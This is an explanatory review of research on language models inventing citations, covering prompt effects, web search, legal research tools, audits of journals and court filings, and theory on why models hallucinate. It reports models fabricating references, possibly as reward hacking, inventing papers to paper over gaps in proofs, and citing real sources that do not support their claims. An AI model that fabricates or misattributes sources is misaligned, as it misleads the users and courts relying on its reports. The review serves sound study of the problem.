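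*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked whether 40,840 references, including court cases, existed. It classified 42.9% of all the references as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. US cases missing from CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, counted as unverifiable, so the 42.9% excludes any invented US cases.

Software package names are more like titles, because a made-up name usually matches nothing in the public registry where programmers download packages. But looking up the name can stop working as a check if somebody registers it. An attacker has a reason to do so, since a programmer who trusts the model's suggestion will then install whatever the attacker uploaded under that name.

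### How the prompt changes the rate

Besides limiting the publication years, *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* varied the task in two other ways. One prompt asked for a survey of several approaches with eight references instead of five. This raised the confirmed share of Claude Sonnet's references from 38.1% to 47.5%, but for the open model Qwen 2.5-14B, the share labelled as fabricated rose from 44.2% to 54.7%. A broad survey lets a model choose well-known papers, which presumably helps only if it remembers enough of them. Another prompt, which told the models not to claim access to memorised training documents, changed little. When all three constraints were combined, the program could confirm only 0.5% of GPT-4o's references.

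In 36 documents written by Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, Davis and Mahmoud likewise found more invalid or inconsistent references when citation requirements were stricter. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims. A looser prompt may therefore lower the fabrication rate without making the text more reliable. The sample is small, and "invalid or inconsistent" covers metadata errors as well as fabricated references.

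Models still invent references when told not to. Seifi and Seyfi's prompt included such an instruction, yet 28.3% of the references were invented. They did not run the same prompt without it, so the instruction may have helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues tested three open models with and without an instruction to say that they could not verify a citation if they were unsure of it. With the instruction, the share of low-scoring answers that named a specific case fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral-7B. None of the three became noticeably better at naming the right cases.

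A prompt can also change how many references a model gives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* found that responses averaged 1.48 references when the prompt included a cue that citations were expected, compared with 0.97 for a prompt of matched length. If the fabrication rate stayed constant, responses to the cued prompt would contain about 50% more invented references.

### Do models cite when nobody asks?

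Naser's control prompts asked models to explain the same topics but told them not to cite papers or authors, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a reference. Naser concludes that models invent references only because people ask for them. The result shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite, but it doesn't show that they would leave out references if the prompt didn't mention them.

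In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 90 research-level mathematics problems each, without internet access. The models were asked only to solve the problems, but 87.4% of the 720 solutions mentioned at least one source. An AI agent searched the web for all 19,864 mentions and judged 17.6% of them to be fake. At least one fake appeared in 54.0% of the solutions. Most of the fakes were invented titles or false attributions, which the models used to support steps in their arguments.

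How often models invent references seems to depend on the kind of question. A simple keyword count found citation-like phrases in 67% of solutions to research-level problems and 10% of solutions to problems from AIME, a high-school competition. In a separate test, Son and colleagues told one model to attempt the problem itself and to point out any steps it could not resolve. The share of responses with fabricated references fell from 38% to 7%. Perhaps the model had been inventing papers to fill gaps in its proofs, and did so less when told to point out the gaps instead.

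### Early studies and the problem of comparison

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics suitable for first-year students, then checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. In law, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an early finding by Dahl and colleagues that general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries, though that figure also counts false statements about real cases.

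In the test by Topaz and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo invented a reference in 61.2% of its responses and GPT-5.5 in 14.5%, on the same biomedical passages. Several of the best models in that test have rates similar to GPT-4's 18%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that little has changed, because the tasks differ. A passage from a biomedical paper calls for a specific reference, so the model has less freedom to cite famous works than it does in a student essay on Stonehenge.

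| Study | Models | Field | Task | Check | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | Biomedicine | Supply one missing reference | Four indexes, matches reviewed by hand | 55.4% of responses |
| Naser | 10 | Four fields | List eight or more papers, or choose five from a list | Three indexes | 41.7% of references; about 17% after correction |
| *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* | 4 | Six fields | Write a text with five or eight references | Two indexes | 16–55% of references; 33–75% after correction |
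| Seifi and Seyfi | 3 | Neurocritical care | List ten recent papers | By hand | 28.3% of references |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Mental health | Write a literature review | By hand | 19.9% of references |
| Son and colleagues | 8 | Mathematics | Solve a research problem | AI agent with web search | 17.6% of mentions |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | Colombian law | Answer legal questions | AI judge | 1.6% of numbered citations |
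| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 42 general topics | Write a short paper | By hand | 55% and 18% of references |

The rows differ in too many ways to compare directly. The choice of denominator alone can change the result threefold. In the mathematics study, 17.6% of mentions were fake, but 54.0% of solutions contained a fake. The task can matter even more. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references when it could choose any ten recent papers on a neurocritical care topic. Its successor, DeepSeek-V3.1, invented a reference in 43.9% of its responses when Topaz and colleagues asked it for the specific reference missing from a passage.

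Even the order of the models can reverse between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o-mini and the two Llama 4 models appear in both of the largest comparisons. Of these five, Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest fabrication rate in the test by Topaz and colleagues, even excluding the responses in which it declined, but the highest in Naser's test, at either cut-off.

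## What does web search change, and does a real reference mean a supported claim?

Web search makes invented references much rarer, but many of the real references don't fully support the claims they are cited for. In one test on research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%. Nearly half of the model's claims still cited a real source that didn't fully support them, about the same share as without search.

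### How a model with search gets its references

A model with search can send a query to a search engine. The engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and the software around the model adds these to the text the model is continuing. The model may then open some of the pages, which adds their contents too. Legal research products work similarly, but search their own collections. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* describes this arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, as a language model combined with a database of legal documents.

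With web search, the model still writes one token at a time, but the probability of each token now also depends on the retrieved text. If that text contains a suitable paper's title and authors, copying them is usually the most likely continuation. This works even for a paper too obscure for the model to have recalled.

An invented reference therefore points to a different fault when a model can search. A model answering from memory usually invents a reference because it can't recall a suitable paper. A model with search could have copied a real one or reported that the search found nothing. If it still gives an invented one, it may have skipped the search or ignored the results and written from memory. It may also have merged details from two pages, or accurately copied a reference that somebody else had invented.

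Search also leaves a log of the pages that the system retrieved, which a developer can compare with the pages cited in the answer. A cited page that isn't in the log probably came from memory, even if it exists. This comparison is a better test of honesty than checking whether the page exists, because a reader will assume that a system with search found its sources by searching. Outside researchers rarely see these logs, so they have to test the references directly.

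### Web addresses that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,300 web addresses from answers that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. A program requested each address and, if the page didn't load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. Rao and colleagues called a dead address "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it had none.

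Between 5% and 18% of each system's web addresses didn't load. The share with no record of ever having existed ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. "Deep research" products carry out many searches and write a long report. The two in the study had a combined share of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems with ordinary search. The high combined share mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of the pair's addresses. OpenAI's product had a share of 3.5%, lower than that of six of the eight ordinary systems.

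The mix of stale and hallucinated addresses is a clue to where a system got them. Search engines sometimes list pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from search results should occasionally cite a stale one. About two thirds of the dead addresses from OpenAI's deep research product were stale. None of the roughly 110 dead addresses from four other OpenAI models were. Rao and colleagues suggest that these four models were not taking addresses from search results, but they could not see the systems' internal workings to confirm it.

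A reference with a hallucinated address isn't necessarily fabricated, because the page may exist elsewhere on the same site. In that case, the wrong address is a metadata error. An address that loads can also lead to an unrelated page, as the arXiv number in the EFL reference does.

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but one of the errors they describe raises them. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that disappeared before being archived counts as hallucinated. But an invented address passes if the website returns a working page for every request. It isn't clear which error is larger.

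They also tried to fix the problem with urlhealth, a small program that checks whether an address loads and, if it doesn't, whether the archive has a copy. They gave it to three newer models so that the models could check their addresses and replace the bad ones before finishing an answer. On 435 questions written by experts in various fields, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

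The tool clearly helps, but the final rates are probably too low. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini, the paper reports that 1.8% and 0.5% of the corrected addresses were hallucinated, but that only 0.6% and 0.1% were dead. Every hallucinated address is dead, so these figures can't all be right. The tool also could not classify between 10% and 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visitors. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 89% worked or were only blocked. If the other 11% were dead, counting the same share of all unclassified addresses would add one or two percentage points to each model's rate.

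Some of the improvement may have come from citing less. On the full set of questions, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 addresses per question without the tool and 11 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 28 to 18, while Gemini hardly changed. Leaving out a source that one can't confirm is reasonable, but it means that the models did not replace every bad address with a working one.

A model also has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still bad.

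### Checking the claim against the source

None of these checks covers what the cited page says. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced the test. The reference was correct in every detail, but the paper says the test's answers should not change over time.

The example comes from Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark that measures both kinds of failure. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions based on the abstracts of arXiv papers published no later than 2023. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had 5 to 30.

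Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question, and a second language model, playing the user, reads the conversation and asks a follow-up, then another. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. (Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for these the researchers looked for packages and functions that don't exist.)

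A program built around GPT-5-mini then judges the answers. It extracts each claim with its reference and searches the web for the cited source in up to five rounds. It downloads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. It uses these to decide whether the reference matches a real work and whether that work supports the claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three fields with citations and judged five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and field.

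On the research questions, search reduced reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Content failures, where the source did not support the claim, fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

These content failures include claims whose reference had already failed, because the judge is instructed to mark a claim as unsupported if it can't find the source. To find the share of claims that cite a real source but go beyond it, we can subtract the share with reference failures from the share that failed in either way.

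| Model | Reference failed | Reference passed, claim unsupported | Both passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, about a quarter of Claude's references that passed the first check did not support the claim, compared with about half of GPT-5.2's. Search made GPT-5.2 more reliable overall, nearly doubling the share of claims that passed both checks, but the share of unsupported citations among all its claims hardly changed. Measuring only whether the references existed would make the two models look almost equally good with search, even though GPT-5.2 had twice as many unsupported citations.

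Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results, so a model might see only an abstract or a short extract and still cite the paper for details that neither contains. Second, Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. An encyclopedia article is easier to read and summarise correctly, so some of Claude's advantage may come from its choice of sources rather than from using them more carefully. Both models came out in late 2025, and their successors may do better.

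In the three fields with citations, failure rates also rose as the conversations went on, and the models sometimes repeated incorrect references from their own earlier turns. Without search, GPT-5.2 reused 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation, and Claude Opus 4.5 reused 10 of 256. Once an invented reference is in the conversation, the model can copy it as it would a search result.

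### How strict is the judge?

The judge requires the source to support every part of a claim. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should ask struggling students guiding questions, and gave examples for a physics class. The judge rejected the claim because the book does not contain those examples. The human annotators and a rival judge that used OpenAI's web search accepted it because the examples illustrated advice that Dweck does give.

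The judge can also be too lenient. It accepted a claim that a US trademark decision about the name "Fish-Fri" sets out a general rule on puns and double meanings. A human annotator read the decision and found no such rule, only a narrower point from which someone might infer one.

Two postgraduate students independently annotated about 120 claims from ten answers to the research questions. The judge's decisions matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content decisions.

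Those figures show that unsupported citations are common, but they are not precise enough to show exactly how common. The judge and the students disagreed about the content of 12% of claims. If the judge was too strict in all of those cases, its errors could account for about half of Claude's unsupported citations with search, but only about a quarter of GPT-5.2's.

The judge fails a reference if any detail doesn't match, and it failed one real article because the model gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. The reference failure rate with search, 6% to 7% of claims, is therefore an upper estimate of the fabrication rate, which could be much lower.

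### Legal research tools

Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers have made strong promises about their references. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". AI for Lawyers' *Trust But Verify* explains that this means only that the cited cases exist. A tool could keep that promise by citing Brown v. Board of Education, the Supreme Court's decision against school segregation, in answer to every question, whether or not the case was relevant.

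In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered test of three AI legal research tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

These rates count two kinds of failure, so they are not fabrication rates. In a summary that infoDOCKET's *New Findings* (2024) reprinted, the researchers explain that a response could get the law or the facts wrong, or it could be "misgrounded", meaning that it described the law correctly but cited a source that did not support the description. Checking only that a cited case exists would miss both kinds of failure whenever the case is real.

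The study's first version, from May 2024, compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported complaints that this was unfair, because Thomson Reuters had a separate tool for general research. The researchers added that tool within weeks, and the updated study still found a high hallucination rate. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate.

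The age of the tests is a bigger problem now. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. The study is still good evidence that a legal database did not eliminate hallucinations in 2024, but it doesn't show how often today's tools fail.

Fan and colleagues more recently tested general-purpose models on legal questions, 200 of which came from the set that Magesh and colleagues used. Search reduced the share of legal claims that failed either check from 44.8% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but raised it slightly for GPT-5.2 Thinking, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Search helped much less with law than with research papers, perhaps because the models already knew the leading cases. We can't compare these rates with the 17% to 33% for the legal tools, because Fan and colleagues counted claims while Magesh and colleagues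 counted whole responses.

### What an existence check still catches, and what checking support costs

For a system that searches, checking whether references exist mainly finds ones that the system did not copy correctly from a real source. The check is still useful because a model with a working search tool could have looked for a suitable paper, while a model answering from memory may lack the knowledge to name one. Invented references are therefore harder to explain by ignorance when the model can search, although they may reflect carelessness rather than dishonesty.

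A low rate of invented references is harder to interpret. Some products may allow only web addresses that the system has visited, and Rao and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the low rate of OpenAI's deep research product. If so, the low rate is due to the software around the model. Developers can also train a system to cite only the sources it used.

Checking whether references exist also catches a smaller share of failed claims once a model can search. On the research questions, reference failures made up 46% of Claude's failed claims without search and 24% with it. For GPT-5.2, the share fell from 37% to 12%. With search, even a perfect existence check would therefore miss about seven in eight of the GPT-5.2 claims that the judge rejected.

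Checking whether a reference supports a claim takes far more work than checking whether the reference exists. Naser's program needed about a second to look up a reference. The two students who annotated claims for Fan and colleagues took around ten hours to check 120 claims, or five minutes each, because they had to understand the papers first. At that pace, one person would need about three years of full-time work to check a claim for each of Naser's 69,557 references.

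Automatic judging is much cheaper. The web searches for ten answers, with about 120 claims in total, cost $0.11, and the language model that read the results cost more. The whole process cost about a third as much as using OpenAI's own web search as the judge. But a program can only judge a source it can open, and the judge's instructions are not to count a claim as hallucinated when the source is inaccessible. We can therefore learn little from the measured rate about claims that rest on papers behind a paywall.

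Here too, a random sample is enough to measure the rate of unsupported claims. If about a quarter of a system's claims are unsupported, checking 300 would give the rate to within about five percentage points. Someone who knows the field well enough to understand the papers could do this in 25 hours, at five minutes per claim.

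## What do invented references in published papers and court filings show?

Invented references have become much more common in published papers since chatbots came into wide use, but nobody knows exactly how common. Two large audits of overlapping medical literature differ by a factor of about twenty. Courts have issued more than 2,000 decisions about filings with material that AI made up. These counts matter to anyone who relies on papers or court filings, but they are poor evidence about any particular model, because an invented reference reaches print only if an author keeps it and an editor misses it.

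### Subtracting ordinary errors

In the largest audit, Zhao and colleagues searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN, which they used for social science) and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They found no match for 1.54% of the references, but most of these were probably missing from the indexes or had garbled titles rather than being invented.

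Such failures also happened before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore used earlier years to estimate how many references would have had no match anyway, and counted only the excess:

excess = share unmatched now − share unmatched before language models

Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. On average, 0.89% of the papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. These rates are for papers rather than individual references. About 235 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 had an invalid reference. At the earlier rate we would expect about 130, which leaves an excess of 105. Ordinary error could therefore explain more than half of the affected papers from 2025.

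Some of those ordinary errors look just like a chatbot's inventions. A USENIX Security paper from 2022, before ChatGPT, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", which does not appear in the conference proceedings listed in the citation. Sixteen papers give the same wrong title for a paper on AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, apparently because the "cite" button on the peer-review site OpenReview supplied it. Such metadata errors make up 136 of the 739 references that Xu and colleagues count as invalid.

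By August 2025, the excess Zhao and colleagues found had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025. The estimate is statistical, so it doesn't identify which references are invented.

It also assumes that ordinary failures stayed at the level the earlier years would predict. If authors now cite more very recent papers that the indexes have not yet added, some of those references will be counted as invented. But there is good evidence that language models caused at least part of the rise. ArXiv subfields where authors appeared to use AI more in their writing also tended to have a higher excess (correlation 0.441), and papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted wording had more unmatched references.

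### Two audits of one archive

Maxim Topaz, who led the test of 26 models, also led an audit of PubMed Central that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, gives the same figures. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, which looks like a slip. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 among papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026.

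Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references, but the rates they found were very different. At the end of 2025, the Lancet team was finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The team checked about 39 references per paper, so this is 0.013% of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive a few months earlier was 0.27%, about twenty times as high.

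The most likely reason is that the Lancet team checked only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 23% of references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). The team looked up each number and compared the record with the reference. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's number, as the homocysteine references did.

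A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article points out that few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers, so publishers or the archive itself probably add most of them by matching references to PubMed. If so, most invented references would get no number and fall into the excluded 23%. Only about 1.1% of the excluded references would have to be invented for the two audits to agree. That seems quite possible, although nobody has checked those references.

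The Lancet team also applied several filters to avoid labelling real references as fabricated. CIDRAP reports that the method's precision is 91%, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 references are probably fabricated. Practical Neurology notes that the validation did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the method catches. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about the methods.

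A smaller analysis also suggests that the Lancet figure is too low. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI sampled more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025. Grounded AI's software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to an apparently nonexistent work and 22 had only genuine references, but they could not settle the other 13. Even if no publication outside the top 100 had an invented reference, the 65 would be 1.6% of the sample. The software also flagged a few hundred others, which nobody checked.

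Naddaf and Quill also cite two audits of computer science conferences, one by Sakai and colleagues and one by Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo. The table compares them with the others.

| Audit | Publications from 2025 | Share with a suspect reference |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.2% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | At least 1.6% |
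| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three computer science conferences | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four other computer science conferences | 2–6% |

These audits count somewhat different things. Bienz and colleagues include reworded titles of real papers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), a more recent conference audit, includes references to real works if their author lists are substantially wrong. That is a metadata error, though one that models often make.

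Zhao and colleagues' estimate is higher than any of these. At about 50 references per paper, it implies one invented reference for every seven papers in PubMed Central. If affected papers have one or two each, as in the Lancet audit, roughly a tenth of papers would contain at least one. The true figure is very probably well above the Lancet team's count, but it may be below Zhao and colleagues' estimate if something besides invention has made references harder to match.

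### Court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main count of court cases involving AI hallucinations. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

Each entry is a decision in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material AI had made up, except for a few where the use of AI was only alleged. Most involve invented cases, but the database also covers false quotations and misrepresentations of real cases, so the total is not an exact count of filings with invented cases. We can't calculate a rate from it because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many inventions the courts missed. Charlotin's coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records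 are easier to obtain.

In the best-known entry, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them at first and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 for acting in bad faith. Invented cases in an entry like this are evidence that a model produced false text, but the judge's finding of dishonesty was about the lawyers.

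The number of cases seems to be falling, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, which may be right. However, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added about 230 older cases during 2026. If 86 more cases were added to the third quarter, it would match the first quarter's current count, although the first may grow too.

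The count also depends on who files. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They are less likely than lawyers to have access to a legal database, so the number of cases could rise simply because more of them use chatbots.

### From a model's answer to a published reference

The share of published references that are invented depends on several things besides the model. Roughly,

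published rate = share of references taken from a model × fabrication rate × share of inventions that authors miss × share that reviewers and editors miss

Suppose authors take 5% of their references from a model that invents 20% of them, authors miss half of the invented ones, and reviewers and editors miss 80% of those that remain. The share of published references that are invented is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4%. If a better model invents only 10% of its references, but authors trust it more and take twice as many references from it, the share is still 0.4%.

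Differences between collections suggest that the rate of invented references depends heavily on the authors. Authors on SSRN and bioRxiv could use the same chatbots in August 2025, yet the excess was nine times as high on SSRN. Models don't seem to be especially bad at citing social science, since it had the highest share of confirmed references in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* The difference more likely comes from how authors use the models and how carefully they check the references, or from problems with matching SSRN references. Zhao and colleagues also found higher rates among solo authors and small teams, who have fewer people to notice a mistake.

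Many researchers admit that they don't check references carefully. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 respondents said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 AI users said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. The sample is small, and people may well understate their own carelessness.

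Journals may remove many invented references by rejecting whole manuscripts while rarely correcting the references in those they accept. Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after publication. That finding is compatible with Shockman's claim because the study followed only papers that journals eventually published.

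Screening can therefore lower the rate of invented references in published papers even if the models stay the same. Before the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a major machine learning conference, GPTZero checked more than 700,000 references in submissions and flagged 9,000, from about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to review. The organisers rejected any of these manuscripts that proved to contain invented references, so an audit of the accepted papers would miss those references.

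Published counts also rarely identify the model. Social Science Space found that no model was named in most of the court incidents up to mid-December 2025. For example, in a 2023 appeal in Western Australia, the judges wrote that the authorities cited by a Mr Nash did not exist and that he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. The database lists the tool as "Implied". The Lancet team could not determine what caused the fabricated references in papers. They mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) as possible causes.

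Even when authors name the tool they used, it may be unclear whether a person or the tool introduced the mistake. A 2026 paper in the *International Dental Journal* cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, listing *Nature* as the journal and giving a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. Brett Duane, one of the paper's authors, told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to find possible references and had checked them all, but that this one had slipped in during drafting. ChatGPT has run on many different models, so its name alone does not identify which model the team used.

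Finally, published references lag behind the models. The Lancet team puts the time from submission to publication at 100 to 200 days, so a paper that appeared in mid-January 2026 was probably submitted between late June and early October 2025. Its authors may have collected the references months earlier, perhaps with a model that was already old. If a developer halved a model's fabrication rate today, an audit of published papers would probably not detect the change for at least several months.

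## Does a model know when a reference is invented?

Models often show signs of doubt when they invent references. If a model answers the same request several times, it tends to repeat real references but not invented ones. When researchers questioned GPT-4 about its own references, its answers distinguished real titles from invented ones fairly well. But a model can be less sure of an invented reference than of a real one without believing that the invented one is false.

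### Facts that appear only once

A model might invent facts even if it could tell invented facts from real ones. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model that predicts text well has to invent arbitrary facts at a predictable rate. Arbitrary facts are those that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt.

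The model also has to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the claims it makes with a given probability appear, on average, about that often in real text.

Suppose the training text consists of a million posts about lunches, and half of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. By the standard Good-Turing estimate, the chance that a new post describes a lunch not in the training text is the share of posts whose lunch appeared exactly once, or 50%. A calibrated model therefore has to give about half of its probability to lunches it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and far more possible lunches are false than true, so nearly all the unseen lunches it describes will be invented.

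If no unseen lunch is likelier than any other, then for at least 99% of possible training sets

invention rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With perfect calibration and a million possible false lunches for every true one, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007. At least 49% of the lunches that the model describes will then be invented.

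References are arbitrary too, since nobody can deduce a paper's title and authors. But even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, a university website and several indexes, so Kalai and Vempala expect few references, apart from very recent ones, to appear only once. If 2% of a million references appeared only once, the formula would give a minimum invention rate of only about 1%. They therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references.

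Measured rates are far higher, such as Topaz and colleagues' 55.4% of responses. The formula gives only a minimum, so higher rates don't contradict it, but something else must cause most of the inventions. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause, because a model has to store many kinds of information besides titles. Prompts can also cause inventions. No true sentence begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", so a model completing it will invent names unless it breaks off with an admission of ignorance, which is rare if its training text contains few sentences that break off that way.

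The proof applies even to a model that can perfectly distinguish lunches it has seen from those it hasn't, because the model would still have to produce both to match real text. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model would invent facts if its goal were to predict text. We therefore can't tell from an invention alone whether the model could have recognised it as one.

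### Asking a model about its own references

Agrawal and colleagues tested this by questioning models about titles the models had produced. They drew 200 computer science topics at random from a standard list of 543 and asked each of six models for five existing references per topic, or 1,000 titles per model. Based on a web search for each title, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and the open model Llama 2 70B 66.2%. They then asked each model two kinds of question about every title, without letting it look anything up.

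The model answered three versions of a direct question about whether the paper existed, ten times each. The first contained only the question, the second added that a language model had produced the title, and the third also included other titles for comparison. The model's score on each version was the share of yes answers.

For an indirect test, the researchers asked the model who wrote the paper. They did this three times in separate sessions, so the model could not see its earlier answers, and then had the same model estimate how far the lists of authors overlapped. The idea comes from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. A model may well say every time that an invented paper exists, but it is less likely to make up the same authors every time. In one example, the model said that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but attributed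 it to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

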